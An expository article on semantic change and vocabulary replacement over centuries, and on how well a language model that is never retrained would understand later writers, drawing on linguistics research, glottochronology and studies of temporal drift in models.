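# Language change over centuries and language models that are never retrained

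## What happens when a language model stays fixed and the language does not?

Every living language changes. Speakers coin words, drop others and use old ones in new ways. After about a thousand years of such changes, most English speakers cannot read Old English without study. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, changes only when its developer changes it. It produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, an ability it learned from a huge collection of writing that stops at some date. A model that is never retrained is called a frozen model. It can still read new text that people give it, but its internal numbers stay the same, so it keeps the language of that collection. How well would a frozen model understand people who write decades or centuries later, and would it still grasp what they want from it?

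Frozen models already exist. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has committed to preserving every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, and wants to be able to make old models available again. The company may not last for centuries, but digital files can be copied exactly, so a stored model could in principle run unchanged long after its developer is gone.

### How a model acquires the meanings of words

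A language model learns how words are used from its training text, not from a dictionary. Developers split this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what the model computes from a text. After training on trillions of tokens, they hold a detailed record of which words people use together, and in what order.

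Long before computers could test the idea, linguists argued that such a record contains much of a word's meaning. The British linguist J. R. Firth held in 1957 that we know a word by the company it keeps. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the everyday example of a reader who meets an unknown word in an article and works out roughly what it means from the sentences around it.

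*Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) represents a word's meaning numerically, based on the words that occur near it. The simplest of its methods counts how often a word occurs within four words of each other word, and compares that count with what chance would produce. The resulting list of scores is a word embedding, and words with similar embeddings tend to have similar meanings. The scores depend entirely on the text. In nineteenth-century writing, "broadcast" occurs near "seed" and "scatter", because farmers broadcast seed by throwing it. In late twentieth-century writing, it occurs near "radio" and "transmit". Modern language models compute a new representation of a word each time it occurs, which helps them distinguish between its senses, but they too depend on the usage in their training text.

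Even the year that a model treats as current comes from usage in its training text. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether each model favoured "was" and "were" or "is", "are" and "will" as the next word. The first year at which the present and future forms became more likely than the past ones was, on average, within about ten months of the end of the model's training text. For two of the models, counts of years and verb tenses in the training text gave a similar pattern.

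### Loss and bits per byte

Researchers need a number for how well or badly a model predicts a text. The usual one is the loss: take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and add them up. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, and an improbable token costs a lot. Longer texts have higher totals, so researchers often divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters (a plain English letter takes one). *Parameter Golf* (2026) explains the result as the storage that a text would need if a compression program used the model's predictions. With p for the probability of each token and B for the number of bytes:

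bits per byte = (sum of −ln p over all tokens) ÷ (ln 2 × B)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts natural logarithms into bits. Suppose a text consists of "awful storm", which is 11 bytes and, for this model, two tokens:

Probabilities of 1/8 and 1/256 give (2.08 + 5.55) ÷ (0.693 × 11) = 1.0 bits per byte. Probabilities of 1/64 and 1/65,536 give (4.16 + 11.09) ÷ (0.693 × 11) = 2.0 bits per byte.

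The small baseline model in *Parameter Golf* reached 1.22 bits per byte. The figure rises sharply on unfamiliar language. One model in *TokEval* (2026), a study of ways to cut text into tokens, scored about 1.19 on the 31 languages in its training text. For comparable models, the average over all 215 languages in the same test collection was between 2.6 and 2.7. Scripts use different numbers of bytes per character, so this gap is only a rough guide to how unfamiliar the other languages were.

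Bits per byte has two weaknesses as a measure. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that it favours some ways of splitting text into tokens over others. For example, two untrained models differed by 0.88 bits per byte because of their tokenizers alone. A frozen model keeps its tokenizer, so this affects comparisons between models more than comparisons of one model across dates. The more serious weakness is that bits per byte may not reflect how well a model performs tasks. Across 85 versions of one network with different tokenizers, it was only weakly related to scores on grammar, mathematics and programming tests. It depends on how well a model predicts every detail of the wording, while success at a task may depend on a single choice. A frozen model may therefore understand later text even if it predicts it badly, and good overall prediction does not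 rule out missing an important word.

Some years' texts are also harder than others for any model. To correct for this, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, subtract the loss of a model that learned from text of the test year itself. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model that learned from text of year s, the excess loss is L(s, t) − L(t, t). This isolates the effect of temporal misalignment, the difference in period between the text a model learned from and the text people use it on.

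### What freezing fixes, and what it leaves open

A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 for that model. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs from August 2023, for Claude Opus 3, to January 2026, for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Models overview* also gives an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the training cutoff is January 2026 and the reliable knowledge cutoff is August 2025. One plausible reason for such gaps is that people keep writing about events for years, so training data that ends soon after an event includes little of that writing.

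A model with frozen weights can still use new text. GPT-6 Astra can take in about a million tokens at once, the length of several novels, and can search the web. Its users can therefore give it this morning's news or a dictionary published long after its training cutoff. Researchers call a model's use of such material in-context learning. The material changes the model's output but not its weights.

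A model that is never retrained can predict a new word much better if the word has already appeared in the text it is reading. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained a model on articles up to September 2017 and tested it on news from 2018 and 2019. They picked out words that were new or had suddenly become common, and measured perplexity, a form of loss that can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. Perplexity was about 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article. The second time, it was 76 if the first appearance was still within the stretch of text the model could use, and above 2,700 if it was not. Lazaridou and colleagues point out that the model could simply copy the word from the earlier passage, so the improvement does not show that it had worked out what the word means.

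A language model can correctly report new information from its prompt while some of its habits from training barely change. When van Adrichem and colleagues told models in the prompt that it was a different year, the models stated that year in 94.6 percent of cases, over 351 years tested. The year implied by their verb tenses moved to the new date in only 1.7 percent. The choice of tense after a date is a narrow habit, and word senses may well change more easily.

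### Five kinds of change

Several different things happen to a language community after a model's cutoff, and "the model is out of date" covers all of them.

Facts can change even when the language does not. Lazaridou and colleagues use the example of whether the United States has ever had a female Vice President. The words in that question mean what they did in 2019, but the right answer has changed from no to yes.

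People also come to write more about some topics and less about others. In the news articles that Lazaridou and colleagues used, the model's predictions worsened faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Thomas and colleagues sorted web pages by subject and found that the mix of subjects moved further from that of 2013 in almost every later year. Part of this shift comes from how the pages were collected, because the organisation that gathers them began to cover many more sites in 2017.

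Languages also gain newly coined words, or neologisms. One is "COVID-19", which could not have appeared in the training data of any model with a cutoff before late 2019. In a large news collection, Lazaridou and colleagues found that about 27 percent of the distinct words in a given month had never occurred in the training period, though that count includes names as well as neologisms. A new word can also replace an old one for the same thing, which linguists call lexical replacement. For example, "dog" replaced "hound", which English speakers once used for any dog.

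Linguists call it semantic change when a word keeps its form while its senses, or the balance among them, shift. "Awful" is an example. The Wordorigins.org article *awesome / awful* (2025) quotes a late ninth-century Old English translation of Boethius that calls the Romans "egefull", or fearsome, to many peoples. For centuries afterwards, people could still call God awful. The article dates the plain modern sense, "very bad", to an American satirical poem of 1809, which describes the nation as in "an awful situation". Even experts find the boundary between the senses hard to draw. The *Oxford English Dictionary* counts a 1781 letter about "awful weather" as an example of the modern sense, but the article argues that the weather had frightened the writer and that the word still carried its old force. Merriam-Webster still lists the adjective's oldest recorded meaning, now as its third sense.

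People can also keep a word and its dictionary sense but apply it by a different standard. "A reasonable working day" is ordinary English in both 1850 and 2026, but a day that many employers thought reasonable in 1850 would now strike most people in rich countries as abusive. A model can define "reasonable" correctly and still apply the wrong century's norm. *ChronoCulture* (2026) offers some evidence that models have trouble with such changes. It compared models' predictions of survey answers in an earlier and a later period with people's actual answers. Where those answers had shifted, a model's predictions for both periods usually lay closer to the actual answers from just one of them. Models told the periods apart more often when the shift was large, but still only in a minority of cases.

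The five kinds need different repairs. A news report can supply a missing fact, and an unknown word is at least recognizable as unknown. But when a familiar word has a new sense or falls under a new norm, there may be no outward sign that anything is wrong.

### Old text in, future text out

A model with a 2026 cutoff has trained on the King James Bible and Jane Austen, and on the dictionaries and commentaries that explain their vocabulary to later readers, but on nothing from 2126. Its skill with old prose is therefore weak evidence of skill with future prose. It can interpret "awful" correctly in a seventeenth-century sermon because people have since written down what the word used to mean. No such explanations exist in its training text for changes that come after the cutoff. The model may have learned how meanings generally shift, and could perhaps guess that some familiar word will become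 an insult, but it has no evidence about which one. Consistent with this, Thomas and colleagues found that models' performance drops more when they are trained on earlier text and tested on later text than when the order is reversed.

A frozen model computes the same probabilities from the same text in any century, but as words change meaning, its responses may no longer match what people want. Imagine a model frozen in 1750, when "awful" could mean awe-inspiring. If a clergyman of that time asked it for an awful hymn, it would pick something solemn, as he intended. Someone who typed the same request today, probably as a joke, would want a bad hymn, but the model would still pick something solemn. A modern clergyman who wanted the solemn hymn would ask for an "awe-inspiring" one, which might confuse the model.

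A frozen model keeps interpreting the same words in the same way, while the words people use to express a given wish change over time. Users need the model to recover the wish from the wording of their own time. People also leave much of what they want unstated. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026), which examines how much any system could infer about speakers' intentions from text alone, gives the example of an utterance about a stone slab that is, in context, a request to fetch the slab. Readers fill such gaps using shared habits, which are as specific to a period as its vocabulary is.

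Nobody can yet observe these effects over centuries. The main test by Lazaridou and colleagues used text written up to two years after the training text, and the web collections of Thomas and colleagues cover 2013 to 2025. Extending a two-year trend to three hundred years means extrapolating to 150 times the observed span. Historical linguistics covers centuries, but its evidence concerns human speakers and the texts they left. Vintage models, which are trained only on text published before a chosen historical date, provide some evidence about language models over longer spans. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several, including TypewriterLM, which was trained on English written before 1913.

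Joining these pieces means assuming that languages will keep changing as they have before. Linguists routinely make this assumption when they reconstruct the past, with good results. It is less safe for the future, because language models now write some of the text from which people, and later models, learn usage. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector of machine-written text over two large web collections. Its estimates stayed flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, then rose sharply.

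## How and why do words change their meaning?

Textbooks still sort changes of meaning into types that linguists worked out in the first half of the twentieth century. Elizabeth Closs Traugott's overview of the field, *Semantic change*, lists six main types: broadening, narrowing, metaphor, metonymy, pejoration and amelioration.

Broadening makes a word cover more things. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) gives the example of "moon", which once meant only the Earth's satellite. In the seventeenth century, after Galileo saw four bodies circling Jupiter, writers extended the word to the satellites of other planets. Narrowing does the reverse. "Girl" used to mean a young person of either sex, and *Syntactic language change in English and German* dates the first uses of its present meaning to the fifteenth century.

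A metaphor transfers a word to something similar, as when engineers in the 1960s called a small pointing device with a cable a "mouse". Metonymy transfers it to something associated with the original. English speakers borrowed "toilet" from French in the sixteenth century for a piece of cloth, and in the seventeenth they narrowed it to the cloth that covers a dressing table. By metonymy it then came to mean the table, and later the washing people did there. In the nineteenth century Americans adopted it as a polite word for a lavatory, and in the 1890s it narrowed again, to the bathroom fixture.

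Pejoration gives a word a worse meaning. An eleventh-century "ceorl" was a man of low or no rank, but by the thirteenth century a "churl" was a contemptible man. Amelioration gives a word a better meaning, as when "nice" went from "foolish" in the Middle Ages to "pleasant" by the late eighteenth century.

These types describe the results of change. Some of them form opposite pairs, and Traugott notes that this has led some researchers to think changes of meaning are arbitrary. Checking for regularity requires looking at how a new meaning arises in conversation.

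### From a hint to a meaning

Speakers of one language never agree completely on what its words mean. *Semantic Change and Semantic Stability* (2019) reports that American English speakers distinguish "cobweb" from "spiderweb" in several ways, without noticing that others do it differently. Individuals also use words in new ways all the time, mostly without meaning to, and most of these innovations disappear. Traugott counts an innovation as a change only once other people have taken it up.

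Traugott and Richard Dasher explain how that happens in their book *Regularity in Semantic Change*. They call their account the invited inferencing theory: a speaker's words suggest more than they strictly mean, and the suggestion gradually becomes part of the meaning. Kreyer (2006), in *17.192, Review*, a review of the book, sets out the stages. The word "while", which once meant only "during the time that", can illustrate them with some invented modern sentences:

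1. Someone says, "While Anna worked, Ben slept." The word states only that the two things happened at the same time, but a listener may suspect a contrast, or even a complaint about Ben. The speaker can still deny it, for example by adding that Ben had been up all night.
2. Other speakers begin to use "while" to hint at a contrast, and listeners come to expect one. The time sense is still the main one.
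3. Someone says, "While the first attempt failed in March, the second succeeded in June." The two events did not happen at the same time, so the sentence makes sense only if "while" can itself mean "although".

At the first stage both readings fit, which linguists call a bridging context. Sentences like the third are the evidence that a new sense exists, because the old meaning does not fit them. Traugott dates the "although" sense of "while" to the Middle English period, roughly 1100 to 1500.

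When two words invite a similar inference, it can become part of the meaning of one but not the other. The Old English ancestor of "since" meant "after". Causes come before their effects, so listeners could often infer that the earlier event had caused the later one, and "since" eventually came to mean "because" as well. "After" still invites the same inference, but it has never come to mean "because".

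A word's meaning can change because of the words it often appears with. English speakers borrowed "conceit" around 1400 with the neutral meaning "idea", but they often used it next to words such as "wrong", and the negative tone became part of its meaning. "Concept", borrowed later that century, appeared less often with such words and stayed neutral. A reader in 1400 who knew every type of semantic change could not have predicted from the word alone that "conceit" would turn negative, because the evidence was in sentences that people had not yet written.

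Linguists disagree about whether listeners or speakers drive the process. On one view, listeners misunderstand. A child who hears "all but the sickest children ran the race" might take "all but" to mean "almost all", and enough such mistakes could produce "the jaguars have all but disappeared". On Traugott's view, speakers play an active part by inviting listeners to make the inference. In both cases, a frozen model does not learn the new sense, because it comes from exchanges after the model's training cutoff.

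### Is there a usual direction?

Traugott and Dasher argue that changes of this kind tend to go in one direction. Their main example is subjectification, a shift from meanings that describe the world towards meanings that express the speaker's viewpoint. "While", for example, first meant that two events happened at the same time, which is a matter of fact, and later also came to mean "although", which expresses the speaker's view that they contrast.

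The meaning of "must" has changed more, as shown by dated examples that Kreyer quotes from the book. Around 880, its ancestor usually expressed ability or permission, as in a question that translates as "May I now inquire a little about your fortitude?" Around 1000, a religious writer used it to express an obligation when telling people about their soul's need. By 1586, a writer could use it to express a conclusion, reasoning that someone's grief "must be more" because of a further cause. Someone who knew only the usual sense from 880 would take "you must leave" as permission to leave.

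The book's evidence for a general direction comes from more than a thousand years of texts, mainly in English and Japanese, but Kreyer points out that it is a set of case studies. It does not show what proportion of words in any group followed the predicted path, and it gives few figures for how often each meaning occurred. It also claims only that if a suitable word changes, it will probably change in this direction. Other tendencies have exceptions. Words usually develop from concrete to abstract meanings, but "dull" meant "slow-witted" from about 950, and the sense "not sharp" appears in writing only in the mid-fifteenth century. At most, such tendencies could help a frozen model rank its guesses about an odd sentence.

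### Old and new senses side by side

A new sense rarely replaces an old one at once. *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) writes the usual sequence as A > A+B > B, meaning the old sense alone, then both, then only the new one. Linguists assume a middle stage even where no text from it survives. *Survey in Characterizing Semantic Change* (2024) describes the sequence for "belly", which first meant "bag". People began to use it for the part of the body as well, that use gradually became dominant, and the "bag" sense finally disappeared.

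The middle stage can last for centuries, as it has with "since", and the two senses can even be opposites. "Sanction" entered English from French in the sixteenth century as a noun meaning "law" or "decree". Speakers soon extended it to the penalty for breaking a decree and to the approval needed to issue one. The verb, which dates from the eighteenth century, at first meant only "approve", and the sense "penalize" is no older than the mid-twentieth century. Someone who learned English from texts of 1900 would therefore take "the government sanctioned the company" to mean that the government had approved the company. The sentence is grammatical and plausible in that sense, so the reader would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

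While a word's old and new senses are both in use, a frozen model is less likely to misread it, because many later sentences still use the sense the model learned, and writers who notice an ambiguity may add a clue. This protection weakens as the old sense becomes rare, because writers no longer expect anyone to think of it.

### Why people need or want new meanings

The most obvious cause is that people have new things to talk about. They can borrow a foreign word, build a new one from existing parts or, very often, give an old word an extra sense. *Analyzing Continuous Semantic Shifts with Diachronic Word Similarity Matrices* (Kiyama, Aida and colleagues, 2025) traced "record" through American texts from 1830 to 2010 by comparing the words that occurred near it in each decade. Its use shifted around 1930. Typical neighbours included "chapter" and "journal" in 1840, and "concert" and "sale"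 in 1940, because by then people also used the word for discs that played music.

Words can also change meaning when ideas change. Traugott cites the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's research on the word "evidence", which once meant "clarity" or knowledge based on sight and later came to mean support for a hypothesis. Wierzbicka connects this change with a seventeenth-century shift from valuing certainty to searching for empirical proof.

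Social standing is another cause, because people copy the usage of groups they admire or want to join and avoid words that would mark them as outsiders. Since the 1980s, younger Americans in particular have used "epic" to mean "impressive". A group can also adopt a name that others use against it. In the American Civil War, Confederate soldiers used "Yankee" as an insult for Union soldiers, who then used it with pride.

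A language can borrow a meaning from another language without borrowing the word. The Swedish verb "suga" means "to suck", and Swedish speakers have recently begun to use it to say that something is bad, as English speakers do with "suck". Taboo also changes meanings. People avoid a direct word, and the polite substitute, such as "toilet", gradually comes to mean the thing itself. Many euphemisms and slurs have similar histories.

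Such explanations are much easier to give after a change than before it. Traugott warns that we often cannot tell from the historical record why a change happened, and that the same motives may produce no change. When people redefine a word deliberately, the reason is clearer and the change is quicker. In the 1970s, for example, American lawmakers widened the legal definition of rape so that it no longer depended on the victim's sex or on whether the people involved were married to each other.

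### A slow start, then a rapid rise

Linguists have long believed that new uses spread along an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish. Until recently they had checked this on only a few dozen cases. Feltgen, Fagard and Nadal (2017), in *Frequency patterns of semantic change*, tested it on 408 French words and phrases that had gained new meanings, using 4,674 texts from 1321 onwards. They counted how often each expression occurred per decade and looked for rises that fitted this formula:

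x(t) = x_min + (x_max − x_min) ÷ (1 + e^−(ht + b))

Here x(t) is the frequency in decade t, x_min and x_max are the frequencies at the start and end of the rise, h sets its steepness, and b sets when it happens. If h is 1, the rise goes from 12 to 88 percent complete in four decades. Of the 408 expressions, 295 had at least one rise that fitted the curve significantly better than random growth would.

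In 69 percent of the rises, the expression first went through a long quiet period, when it was in use but rare. "De toute façon" (roughly "anyway") stayed very rare for up to 350 years before it took off. To explain this, Feltgen and colleagues built a mathematical model of a speaker who remembers a fixed number of past uses and chooses between an old and a new expression partly by how common each is in memory. The new expression also gets some support from a related context where people already use it. If this support is only just strong enough for it to spread, the new expression stays rare for a long time, with small random ups and downs, and then spreads quickly. In the model, the length of the quiet period does not predict the length of the rise, and the French data are consistent with that.

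These results mainly concern grammatical expressions. Feltgen and colleagues left out ordinary vocabulary because it is more sensitive to historical events. They give the example of "sentence", which went from meaning "verdict" to meaning a string of words. They also measured how often an expression occurred, not what share of its uses had the new sense. The final plateau of the S-curve was usually missing, because most expressions began to decline soon after their peak. The researchers argue that the pattern applies to semantic change in general, but for nouns like "record" that is still an extrapolation.

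If it does apply, the training text of today's models already contains, as rare uses, some of the senses that will be dominant in 2200. A frozen model might then interpret a later sense correctly when the context strongly suggests it. It would still tend to default to the sense that was common before its cutoff, and its training text would not show which of the many rare uses later became ordinary.

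### Do adults keep up?

A language could change even if no adult changed how they used it. Each generation would keep the meanings it learned when young, and old meanings would disappear as their users died. Studies of pronunciation mostly support this account. In *Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon*, Kamath, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether it also holds for word meanings. They used more than 7.9 million speeches from the United States Congress between 1873 and 2010, all by speakers of known age, from 25 to 100.

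To identify senses automatically, the researchers hid each occurrence of a word from a language model and had the model predict substitutes from the surrounding text. For "headed", one group of substitutes included "led" and "chaired", and another included "going" and "moving". They kept 163 senses of 81 words whose share of use had clearly changed. For each sense they then estimated the probability p that a speaker who used the word would use it in that sense:

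p = σ(f(year − α × age) + β)

In this formula, f is a curve that follows the rise or fall of the sense, β allows for differences between speakers and sessions, and σ converts the result into a probability. The important number is α, which sets how much a speaker's age matters. If α is 0, age makes no difference and everyone changes together. If α is 1, the formula contains the year minus the speaker's age, which is the year of birth, so each generation keeps its own usage for life.

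The average α was 0.13, with a 95 percent interval from 0.10 to 0.16. A 60-year-old was therefore about two and a half years behind a 40-year-old, whereas the gap would have been twenty years if the change were purely generational. For the slowest senses, the gap was about eight years. In a few cases older members were slightly ahead, such as in the use of "satellite" to mean a country under another's control. The researchers also followed the six people who used "outstanding" most often in the early and middle twentieth century. Most of them came to use it less in the sense "still remaining", as Congress as a whole did.

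Members of Congress are not typical speakers, and the data include no teenagers, who usually start linguistic changes. The share of a sense may also change because the topics of debate change, even if everyone understands the word as before. But a different kind of study supports the same conclusion. In *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change*, Cain and Ryskin (2025) asked 730 adults aged 18 to 33 and 654 aged 63 to 92 how closely pairs of words were related. Half of the 300 words tested had changed in use between the 1950s and the 1990s. They paired "icon", for example, with "brahma" from 1950s texts and "click" from 1990s texts. Both age groups rated the changed words as closer to their 1990s partners than to their 1950s partners, by almost the same margin. Cain and Ryskin caution that people saw the words without context and that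 many of the changed words were rare, so the test may have missed some differences between the generations.

A frozen model has no equivalent of this lifelong updating. In the formula of Kamath and colleagues, its year would stay at the training cutoff, and whatever it picked up from the text in one conversation would not carry over to the next. Older people mostly keep up with new senses of words, so few of the model's users would have met a fluent speaker whose vocabulary had stopped changing decades earlier, and they would not be practised in dealing with one.

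## How fast is vocabulary replaced over centuries?

Speakers give old words new senses, and they also replace some words entirely, as when "dog" took over from "hound". Linguists have tried to measure how fast this replacement happens since about 1950, at first hoping to date languages whose earlier stages left no written records. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many everyday words a frozen model would not recognize after several centuries.

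### Swadesh's lists of basic meanings

The American linguist Morris Swadesh proposed that everyday vocabulary disappears at a roughly constant rate, an idea he took from radiocarbon dating. Radioactive carbon in dead wood decays at a known rate, so the amount left shows how old the wood is. To measure the rate for vocabulary, Swadesh needed meanings that people everywhere have words for, whatever their technology or religion. The list he published in 1952 has 200 of them, including "ashes", "louse", "night", "to drink", "two" and "who". He later cut it to 100.

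To use a list, a researcher writes down the ordinary word for each meaning at two stages of a language, then counts the cognates, which are words that descend from the same earlier word. Latin "caseum" and Spanish "queso", which both mean "cheese", count as the same word despite the changes in sound and spelling.

*The Basis of Glottochronology* (Lees 1953) applied an early 215-item version of the list to thirteen language histories, such as Old to modern English and Latin to Romanian. Depending on the language, 76 to 85 percent of the words survived a thousand years, and the average was 80.5 percent. Guy's *Bases for New Methods in Glottochronology* gives 86 percent as the figure in general use for the 100-item list, which leaves out many meanings whose words are often replaced.

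The percentages depend partly on who does the scoring. Swadesh found that English had kept 85 percent of the list since about 950, while Lees and a colleague found 77 percent for almost the same period. A language often has two ordinary words for one meaning, and the scorer has to pick one. Italian, for example, has "formaggio", a cognate of the French word for cheese, and "cacio", a cognate of the Spanish one (Serva 2025, *Evolution of the lexicon*).

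### Why a frozen model needs a different formula

If every word on the list has the same chance, r, of surviving a thousand years, the expected share still in use after t thousand years is r^t. If r is 0.86, then 86 percent of the words survive the first thousand years, and 86 percent of those, or 74 percent of the original list, survive the second.

Swadesh's dating method, glottochronology, usually compares two living languages that share a lost ancestor. Both have been replacing words since they split. Norwegians settled Iceland around 900, for example, so *Stability of meanings versus rate of replacement of words* (2018) puts 2.2 thousand years of change between Norwegian and Icelandic, 1.1 thousand on each side. Two words for a meaning still match only if both languages have kept the old one, and the probability of that is r^t × r^t. If c is the share of pairs that match, then c = r^(2t),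 and solving for the time gives:

t = ln c ÷ (2 ln r)

Lees tested the formula for dating language splits on German and English, which shared 58.5 percent of the words on the list. It dated their split to about 716, although Germanic settlers began to arrive in Britain around 449. One possible reason for the late date is that related languages in contact do not lose words independently of each other.

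Between a frozen model and its users, only one side loses words, so the 2 disappears, as it does when Serva compares Spanish directly with Latin:

share of words kept = r^t

The table applies this to both lists. The last column shows the share of words that two living languages would have in common after the same time, which is the wrong figure for a frozen model.

| Years since the training cutoff | Frozen model, 100-item list (r = 0.86) | Frozen model, longer list (r = 0.805) | Two living languages, longer list |
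|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95.6% | 93.7% | 87.8% |
| 500 | 92.7% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| 1,000 | 86.0% | 80.5% | 64.8% |

At these rates, speakers would replace about 13 of 200 basic words in 300 years and about 39 in 1,000 years. Lees mentions two languages with records going back roughly 300 years. Carib speakers on Dominica had kept 93.5 percent of their basic words since 1650, almost exactly the predicted share. Maya speakers in Yucatán had kept 95.8 percent since missionaries recorded their language between 1540 and 1700, slightly more than predicted. Lees was reluctant to rely on periods shorter than 500 years because so few words change in that time.

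Chance matters with such a short list. Even if the rate were perfectly constant, the number of replacements in 300 years could easily be anywhere from 6 to 20. This variation makes estimated dates for recent splits unreliable. For two languages that separated 300 years ago, Serva calculates an error of about 49 percent from chance alone. Chance matters much less when the time is known and we want to estimate how many words remain, which in this example would be between 90 and 97 percent.

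### Icelandic, Norwegian and Greenlandic

The assumption of a constant rate is harder to defend, because Lees's own data did not fit it well. If all thirteen histories had shared one rate, differences that large would have occurred by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Lees kept the average anyway because he considered the rates close enough for practical use.

In 1962 the linguists Knut Bergsland and Hans Vogt showed that some languages replace their basic words at rates far from the average. *Absolute Dating and the Romance Problems on the Bouckaert/Atkinson Model*, published by Languages of the World, gives their best-known comparison. Icelandic replaced about 4 percent of its basic words per thousand years, and closely related Norwegian about 20 percent. Over 300 years, a language would keep 98.8 percent of its basic words at the Icelandic rate and 93.5 percent at the Norwegian rate.

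Their figures for Greenlandic are further apart. Guy reports that West Greenlandic kept 97.2 percent of its vocabulary per thousand years and East Greenlandic 53.7 percent, or 99 and 83 percent over 300 years. If two languages changed at these rates for a thousand years after splitting, the dating formula would put their split more than 2,000 years ago.

History explains part of the contrast between Icelandic and Norwegian. Iceland had very little immigration after its settlement, and its contact with Norway declined from the fourteenth century, while Norwegian took many words from Danish. The Russian linguist Sergei Starostin later argued that glottochronology should leave borrowings out. The Norwegian list of 100 words contains 15 or 16 borrowings, and without them the rate falls to 5 or 6 words per thousand years, close to that of Icelandic. Leaving them out may make the dating method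 workable, but a new word is equally unfamiliar to a frozen model whether speakers borrowed it or coined it.

Newer statistical methods compare many languages at once and check the results against dates known from history. In *Phylogenetic Models of Language Change*, Ryder (2019) used one to re-examine Bergsland and Vogt's cases. Using rates of change from the wider Indo-European family, the method estimated that thirteenth-century Norse was 615 to 872 years old. The true figure is between 660 and 760. But when Ryder treated the date of modern Icelandic as unknown, the method placed it 439 to 560 years in the past, around the year 1500, because Icelandic had replaced so few words.

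*A test of Generalized Bayesian dating* describes the debate over whether vocabulary is replaced at a constant rate as unsettled, and cites a study of Turkic languages in which a constant rate fitted better than a variable one. Still, Ryder's results suggest that an average rate works tolerably well for the common ancestor of several languages but can fail badly for a single language. A forecast for a frozen model could fail in this way, because it concerns the future of the one language that the model's users write.

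The pace of replacement also depends on future events, which no one can know in advance. Serva notes that vocabulary changed quickly when new peoples entered the former territory of the Roman Empire, and more slowly after the Romance languages acquired national standards. Schools and mass publishing might keep English vocabulary changing slowly until 2300, but a large political upheaval could speed it up.

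### Words with long and short half-lives

Some words are also replaced much faster than the average, and others much more slowly. English "tail", German "Schwanz" and French "queue" are unrelated, whereas every Indo-European language uses a form of the same ancient word for "two". In 2007 Mark Pagel, Quentin Atkinson and Andrew Meade estimated a separate rate of replacement for each of 200 basic meanings, using data from 87 Indo-European languages. If these languages have many unrelated words for a meaning, its word must have been replaced often, and the family tree of the languages indicates how much time there was for those replacements.

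They expressed the results as half-lives. A word's half-life is the time after which it has an even chance of having been replaced. The shortest were about 750 years and the longest over 10,000. With h for the half-life and t for the time, both in years:

chance of survival = 2^(−t/h)

A word with a half-life of 750 years has a 76 percent chance of surviving 300 years (2^(−0.4)), and one with a half-life of 10,000 years has a 98 percent chance (2^(−0.03)). Over 1,000 years, the chances fall to 40 and 93 percent. So a frozen model and its users would probably still share the words for "two" and "who" after many of the least stable basic words had been replaced.

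*Correction* (Pagel, 2025) gives newer estimates for three language families. The average Indo-European rate corresponds to a half-life of 3,465 years, which means that about 94 percent of words survive 300 years and 82 percent survive 1,000. These shares are close to Lees's, despite the different method. In the Austronesian family, which includes Malay and Hawaiian, the average half-life is 1,980 years, and about 90 percent of words survive 300 years. Pagel's longest half-life for an Indo-European word is 147,000 years, many times the age of the family. We can infer little from that figure except that the data contain almost no replacements of the word.

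When words differ in stability, vocabulary loss slows over time because the less stable words disappear first. Guy gives an extreme example, in which half of the vocabulary has a 90 percent chance of surviving each thousand years and the other half has a 10 percent chance. After the first thousand years, 50 percent of the words remain. After the second, 41 percent remain, compared with 25 percent if the rate of loss were constant.

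Real lists are less extreme. In a study of Austronesian languages that Guy discusses, a word's chance of surviving a thousand years ranged from 59 percent for "to play" to 99 percent for "five", but most meanings were much closer to the average of 79 percent. With that spread, the simple formula for a frozen model would be wrong by less than one percentage point after 2,000 years. The differences between words therefore hardly affect the totals in the table, though they affect which words disappear.

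### Does frequent use protect a word?

Pagel, Atkinson and Meade found that people replace common words more slowly than rare ones. They counted how often words for the 200 meanings occur in modern English, Spanish, Russian and Greek. In each language, frequency and part of speech together accounted for about half of the variation in the rate of replacement. If this pattern continues, a page of ordinary text will lose a smaller share of its words than the list does, because common words make up most of the text.

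Support from other language families is limited. FORRT's *Frequency of word-use predicts rates of lexical evolution throughout Indo-European history*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one successful replication, by Pagel and Meade themselves. It showed that words for low numbers are also unusually stable in Bantu and Austronesian languages, but it did not test the general link between how often a word is used and how fast it is replaced.

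A comparison within single languages gave a weaker result. *The role of frequency of use in lexical change* examined 1,147 pairs of Latin and Spanish words and 1,231 pairs from Classical and Modern Greek. The researchers scored each pair on a six-point scale from regular sound change to borrowing from another language. More frequent words had changed only slightly less in both histories, and further tests showed that this pattern came from borrowed words, which people use less often. The researchers therefore doubt that frequency is a general mechanism of change.

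The two studies measured slightly different things. The six-point scale includes changes to words that survive, and the word pairs cover far more than the 200 basic meanings. Frequency may be a good guide to which basic words last but a poor one for the rest of the vocabulary. Even for basic words, it leaves much unexplained. *Semantic Factors Predict the Rate of Lexical Replacement of Content Words* found that a word's synonyms, its number of senses and how easily people can picture its meaning also help predict replacement.

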